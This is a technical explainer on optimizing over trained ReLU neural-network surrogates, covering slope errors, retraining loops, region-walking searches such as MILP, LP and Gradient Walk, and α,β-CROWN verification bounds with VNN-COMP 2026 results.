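One study trained 25 decision trees on random resamples of 1,000 food baskets. Requiring all 25 trees to predict an acceptable basket, instead of half of them, raised the real palatability by 11.3% and the cost by 2.5%. With ReLU networks, the same method would multiply the number of neurons in the program by the number of networks. Twenty-five networks of 50 neurons would need up to 1,250 binary variables, and solving time grows steeply with that number. Models trained on the same data also tend to make the same errors where the data are sparse, so their agreement there is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

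A fixed safety margin takes less computation because it needs only one model. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) applies conformal prediction to learned constraints. Basic conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to set a margin that covers the error at a new point with a chosen probability, provided the new point comes from the same distribution as the held-out data. A point that a solver picked for its high prediction doesn't meet this condition, so a guarantee for the optimum needs a further assumption.

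### Right values, wrong slopes

A network can closely match a function's values and still slope the wrong way. Let $f(x) = x$, and let a network start at the same value and alternate between slopes of −1 and 3 on pieces of length 0.01. The network rises as fast as $f$ on average and is never off by more than 0.02, but it falls on half of the range, where a method that follows its slope goes the wrong way. An exact solver avoids this problem because it compares the whole range, and the $2e$ guarantee limits the loss in $f$ to 0.04.

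Exact solving can also go wrong when the search region is a small box. If the surrogate is off by up to $e$ at each end of a box of half-width $\Delta$, its average slope across the box can be off by up to $e/\Delta$. With $e = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, that is 0.5, so a real slope of 0.3 could appear as $-0.2$ and send the search to the wrong side of the box.

Bian and Xie compared the slopes of their smooth networks with the real slopes. In regions of radius 0.01, the largest slope error was typically 5.5% of the real slope, and at radius 3.2 it was 157%. Following the network's slope is sure to improve the real function only while the error is below 100%.

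One remedy is to train on slopes as well as values, which *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (2017) proposed:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(F(x_i) - y_i\right)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left\|\nabla F(x_j) - g_j\right\|^2$$

Here $g_j$ is the real slope at a point, or an estimate from small steps in each direction. *Enhancing finite-difference based derivative-free optimization methods with machine learning* (2025) shows that with such estimates the slope term acts as a penalty on curvature, provided the network fits all the sampled points exactly. In Bian and Xie's tests, 70% of the steps the network proposed passed a check on the real function when training included slopes, compared with 15% when it didn't. Without the slope term, the number of problems solved to high accuracy fell from 84 to 66, compared with 67 when no network was used.

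Results for ReLU networks may differ. The slope of each linear piece depends on the weights, and the biases affect it only by changing which neurons are on, so the slope term gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the biases. The kinks also cause problems for solvers that rely on derivatives. When Yang and colleagues gave a ReLU network model of an engine directly to one such solver, Ipopt had not converged after 3,000 iterations. With a smooth activation, it converged in 25. The mixed-integer encoding avoids this problem because it uses no derivatives of the network.

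### Checking the solution and retraining

One run of the real function at $\hat{x}$ measures the first part of the loss, the overestimate. In the example with three samples, the run at $x = 4$ returns 0 instead of 6. Adding this point and refitting gives, for instance,

$$F(x) = 3\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1) - 3\max(0, x - 2)$$

whose best input is $x = 2$, with a predicted value of 4. The real value there is also 4, so the loop can stop, and in this case it has found the true optimum.

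Agreement between the network and the real function at the solution doesn't prove in general that the solution is the real optimum, because the check doesn't measure the second part of the loss, the network's underestimate at the real best input. If the real function had a narrow peak of height 9 at $x = 3.5$, the refitted network would still predict 1 there. The solver would return $x = 2$, the check would agree, and the loop would end with a value of 4 instead of 9. Retraining corrects overestimates because the solver keeps returning inputs where they occur, but it never returns an input that the network underestimates. Finding those inputs requires sampling elsewhere, such as where the network is most uncertain.

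Yang and colleagues conclude that finding the real function's global optimum requires a loop of this kind. A strict hull constraint limits where the loop can search, because every solution lies inside the hull and adding it to the data never makes the hull larger. Enlarging the hull lets the data spread a little in each round, and the user can return to the strict hull for the final plan.

Sometimes nobody can query the real function. Maragno and colleagues could not give their proposed chemotherapy regimens to patients, so they evaluated the regimens with a separate group of models trained on all the trials, including later ones not used in the optimization. These models predicted an average survival of 12.1 months for the proposed regimens and 10.9 months for those the patients had received. The check avoids the errors of a single model, but it can't reveal an error that all the models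 learned from the same trials.

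## What can be done when the network is too large to solve exactly?

When a network is too large to solve exactly, a user can still use the same linear regions and relaxations to search for a good input or to bound the best output.

### What exact solvers can handle now

In 2019, optimizing exactly over a network with thousands of hidden neurons looked far out of reach. The largest problems Grimstad and Andersson tested had 320 hidden neurons for quadratic functions and 520 for the oil field, and both needed carefully tightened bounds. Solvers have improved since, but not enough to handle networks with thousands of neurons that are trained in the ordinary way and searched over their whole input range. In the tests by Plate and colleagues described earlier, the unpenalized eight-layer networks for carbon dioxide conversion and biomass gasification had only 240 hidden neurons each, yet Gurobi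 12 solved the problem for only two of the ten, even with tightened bounds and two hours per problem.

Networks of the same size can be easy to solve when trained with a weak L1 penalty. Gurobi needed 19 seconds on average for eight-layer biomass gasification networks trained this way, and their errors on new data were almost the same as those of the unpenalized networks. Plate and colleagues also made the unpenalized networks solvable by merging similar neurons and shifting biases. Compressing and solving took 53 seconds per network. When evaluated on the original networks, the resulting inputs were about 0.5% better than the best ones Gurobi had found in two hours of searching those networks directly.

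Networks with thousands of neurons are now routine in verification, where the inputs vary only slightly and most neurons are stable. The 2019 judgement no longer holds there, but it still applies to most large surrogates that were not trained or compressed for optimization.

### Searching one linear region after another

Once the activation pattern is fixed, a linear program finds the best input in the corresponding linear region. Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022) use this to search for the optimum in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*. They draw a random input, run the network to get its activation pattern, set the 0-1 variables to match, and solve the linear program. They repeat this for many inputs and keep the best result. With enough samples, the method is certain to find the optimum. But a sample leads to the optimum only if it lands in a region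 that contains it, and such regions may fill a tiny part of the input space.

It is more efficient to continue from the best point of a region than to start again. Three methods do this in different ways, which a network with one input can illustrate:

$$y = \max(0, x) - 0.5\max(0, x-1) - 1.5\max(0, x-2) + 2\max(0, x-3), \qquad 0 \le x \le 5$$

The output rises to 1.5 at $x = 2$, falls to 0.5 at $x = 3$, and rises again to its maximum of 2.5 at $x = 5$. Suppose the search starts at $x = 0.4$, where only the first neuron is on. The linear program for that region, $0 \le x \le 1$, returns $x = 1$ with output 1.

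MILP Walk, the local search that Perakis and Tsiourvas add to their sampling, searches all the regions that touch the current point. It frees the 0-1 variables of neurons whose pre-activation is zero there, keeps the others fixed, and solves the resulting small mixed-integer program. At $x = 1$ only the second neuron is at zero, so the program covers the inputs from 0 to 2 and the search moves to $x = 2$. There the program covers 1 to 3, and the search stops because it finds nothing better. With $n$ inputs, a corner of a region typically lies on $n$ boundaries, each set by an input limit or a neuron at zero. With 1,000 inputs, a single step can therefore involve hundreds of 0-1 variables.

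In 2024, Tong and colleagues proposed LP Walk, which solves only one linear program per step. After moving from $x_0$ to the best point $x_1$ in the current region, it continues slightly further in the same direction, to $x_1 + 0.01(x_1 - x_0)$, which usually lies in the next region. In the example, it goes from 0.4 to 1, continues to 1.006, and solves the linear program for the region from 1 to 2. This takes it to $x = 2$, and the region beyond has no better point. The extra step can skip a small region if it is too long or be lost to rounding if it is too short. To find new starting points, the method solves the LP relaxation of the whole network, then repeatedly forces a randomly chosen neuron into the opposite state and solves the relaxation again.

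Gradient Walk, which Tong and colleagues proposed in December 2025, solves no program at all when the inputs form a box. Each step follows the slope of the network $F$:

$$x \leftarrow P\big(x + \gamma \nabla F(x)\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the step size, and $P$ moves the result to the nearest allowed input. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the example moves from 0.4 to 0.9 and 1.4, then cycles through 1.65, 1.9 and 2.15. The best of these points gives a value of 1.45. After a set number of steps without progress, the method randomly changes the best point found so far and restarts from there. If it restarts at 3.2, it climbs to $x = 5$, and $P$ keeps it there.

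One gradient step takes a number of multiplications proportional to $dm^2 + nm$ for $n$ inputs and $d$ layers of $m$ neurons. For 1,000 inputs and six layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 7 million, far less work than solving a linear program with thousands of variables and constraints.

When the weights are small, slopes tend to shrink with depth, which makes the steps too short. A variant of Gradient Walk therefore estimates how far away the next region is. If a full gradient step changes neuron $i$'s pre-activation from $z_i$ to $z_i + \Delta z_i$, the neuron would switch after a fraction $-z_i/\Delta z_i$ of that step. The smallest nonnegative fraction across all neurons gives the nearest boundary. If the normal step would cross too few regions, the variant takes a longer one. This at most doubles the computation per step.

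### Which search finds the best input

Perakis and Tsiourvas compared MILP Walk with four mixed-integer formulations on random networks with two layers of 100 neurons. They ran Gurobi version 9.5 for up to one hour on each formulation. With 20 or more inputs, the best output MILP Walk found was 4% to 23% higher than the best found with any of the formulations.

The 2024 study of LP Walk also used random networks, with 10 to 1,000 inputs and one to three layers of 100 or 500 neurons. After an hour, LP Walk's best output was at least 1% higher than MILP Walk's in 64% of cases and at least 1% lower in 12%. Against Gurobi 10, the figures were 55% and 12%. LP Walk did best on larger networks because it could finish more searches:

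| Network | Inputs | Searches finished by LP Walk | Searches finished by MILP Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 100 | 10 | 2,882 | 2,562 |
| 2 layers of 100 | 1,000 | 56 | 12 |
| 2 layers of 500 | 100 | 25 | 1 |
| 3 layers of 500 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |

The study included one trained network, a handwritten-digit classifier with two layers of 500 neurons. The task was to find the most damaging change to each of 50 images. LP Walk did better than Gurobi by at least 1% on 68% of the images, and Gurobi did better on 30%. On 10% of the images, LP Walk found a change that altered the label and Gurobi did not.

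The December 2025 comparison used much larger networks, with 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, two to eight layers, and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 neurons per layer. Each method was tested on 20 networks at each of the 36 sizes and had two hours on a single processor core per network. LP Walk was the best method in the three settings with the smallest depth and width, and it improved relative to the others over time. Gradient Walk did better on larger networks. Its variant with adjusted steps was the best method for six and eight layers but was worse than the plain version for two layers. Tong and colleagues did not rerun Gurobi or MILP Walk.

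All the networks in the 2025 comparison had random weights. Tong and colleagues argue that random functions make the results more representative, but a surrogate fitted to a smooth process can behave very differently, as the effect of training penalties on solving time shows. Most of the surrogates described so far have fewer than ten inputs and a few hundred neurons, which is the end of the range where LP Walk did best. The two hours also did not include tuning the gradient methods, which took almost 19 hours per method for each size, with 45 settings tried on five networks for five minutes each.

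### Fast bounds on a graphics processor

None of these searches shows how far its best input is from the optimum. Verification tools can, because they also use branch and bound. Their bounds take less computation than those of a mixed-integer solver, which usually solves a linear program for each case. A tool such as α,β-CROWN instead passes linear functions through the network, as CROWN does when it tightens neuron bounds. This needs only matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can bound thousands of cases at once. The bounds are usually looser than those from linear programs, but the tool makes up for this by checking many more cases.

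Each case fixes some neurons on or off, and the bound has to take that into account. Take the earlier two-neuron network $y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x-2)$ with $x$ between −1 and 3, in the case where the second neuron is on. Its output is then $2x - 2$, and the triangle relaxation limits the first neuron to $0.75(x+1)$, so

$$y \le 0.75(x+1) - (2x - 2) = 2.75 - 1.25x$$

Over the whole interval this only shows that $y$ is at most 4, a value it takes at $x = -1$, where the second neuron is actually off. Inputs that belong to the case satisfy $x - 1 \ge 0$, so for any $\lambda \ge 0$ we can add a term that never makes the limit too low for them:

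$$y \le 2.75 - 1.25x + \lambda(x - 1)$$

With $\lambda = 1.25$, the right side is 1.5 for every $x$, the same bound a linear program gives for this case. Every nonnegative $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, so the tool can improve $\lambda$ for a few steps and stop at any point.

In the 2026 verification competition, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first, deciding 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, decided 3,108. A deliberately simple entry that only searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, without splitting cases, decided 1,551. The competition had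 eight teams and 16 sets of main-track questions in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and grew to eleven teams and 24 sets in 2026.

Some of these networks are very large for mixed-integer programming. Two sets of questions used image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and one used a classifier with 138 million. But questions about image classifiers typically allow only tiny changes to an image. A set about controllers was closer to optimizing a surrogate over its full domain, because it had to cover the whole range of states of the controlled system. Its networks had 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

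Even on networks trained to be easy to verify, the best tool, α,β-CROWN, sometimes fails to reach an answer. Given 60,000 questions about six such image classifiers, it left 5% unanswered after 1,000 seconds each, and 14% for the worst network. Software errors also matter. The competition counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the fourth-place tool.

### Why a yes/no question can be easier than an optimum

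Verification checks whether the output can cross a fixed threshold, while optimization has to find the best value. As Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEAR*, a verifier knows its threshold from the start and can drop a case as soon as the bound is on the right side of it. An optimizer has to find a solution first, keep improving it, and compare each bound with the best one found so far.

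The two-neuron network has a maximum of 1, and its first relaxation gives a bound of 1.5:

| Question | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Can the output exceed 1.6? | no | the first relaxation |
| Can the output exceed 0.5? | yes | running the network at $x = 0.8$ |
| Can the output exceed 1.2? | no | splitting on the first neuron |

A tool that answers whether a network's output can exceed a given threshold can also find the maximum output, by repeatedly halving the range that could contain it. Starting from a range of 0 to 1.5, eight questions locate the maximum to within 0.01. Questions with thresholds far from the maximum are easy, but the last ones are hard because the bounds and the search have the least room for error near the maximum. Proving that a solution is optimal requires answering a question this close to the maximum.

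α,β-CROWN can also optimize directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how it splits the input domain into boxes, searches each box with gradient steps for good values, and computes a proven bound for each. It discards boxes in the usual way of branch and bound, and if time runs out, the user still has an optimality gap. The objective has to be linear in the network's outputs, but the user can add a nonlinear cost to the network as an extra output. One of the tutorial's examples chooses a control action that minimizes a cost while keeping the system's next state within a safety limit.

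Planning problems often have many more constraints, and a bound that ignores them can stay too optimistic no matter how finely the search splits. For example, Zhou and colleagues minimize $x$ between 0 and 1 subject to $x \ge \tfrac12$. If the bound ignores the constraint, it stays at 0 on any box that contains 0, although the true minimum is $\tfrac12$. Their solver GEAR adds each constraint to the bound with its own multiplier, as α,β-CROWN does for the state of a neuron. GEAR solved 421 of 505 general nonlinear problems within three minutes, and Gurobi solved 401. These were not neural-network problems, and GEAR does not accept whole-number variables, so it can't be used to choose which riser each well feeds.

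### Giving the solver a good starting solution

If a problem needs a mixed-integer solver, a local search can still supply the solver's first solution, called a warm start. The solver can then discard any case whose bound is worse than that solution from the start of its search, but the warm start doesn't change the bounds.

Perakis and Tsiourvas gave Gurobi the best result from 1,000 random samples and then let it run for an hour. For the standard encoding of networks with two layers of 100 neurons, the highest outputs found were:

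| Inputs | Gurobi alone | Gurobi with warm start | MILP Walk alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| 50 | 1.080 | 1.117 | 1.184 |
| 200 | 2.461 | 2.413 | 2.573 |
| 1,000 | 5.971 | 6.923 | 7.495 |

The warm start helped most with 1,000 inputs, but in two rows it made the result worse, probably because a different start changes the order in which the solver explores cases. MILP Walk alone did at least as well as Gurobi in every row.

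The average improvement was 4% for this encoding. Perakis and Tsiourvas report an average of 2,511% for the formulation that splits each neuron's inputs into four groups, but nearly all of it comes from one network whose result rose from −0.03 to 4.54. With 100 or more inputs, the final values of the two-group and four-group formulations matched exactly, which suggests that Gurobi never improved on the starting solution. The warm start still guaranteed a solution in cases where Gurobi alone had found none.

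A warm start would probably not have helped much in the oil-field run that ended with a gap of 7.5%, because the solver had already found the best plan and only failed to prove it optimal. In the deep version, the solver found no plan at all, so a starting solution would have been useful, but it would have been hard to get. Each riser network must output exactly the pressure at the platform, so most inputs are not valid plans, while the searches described here assume that every allowed input is valid. A pruned copy of the network, or a small network fitted to one region, could supply a candidate, but that candidate would still have to meet the pressure requirement in the original networks.
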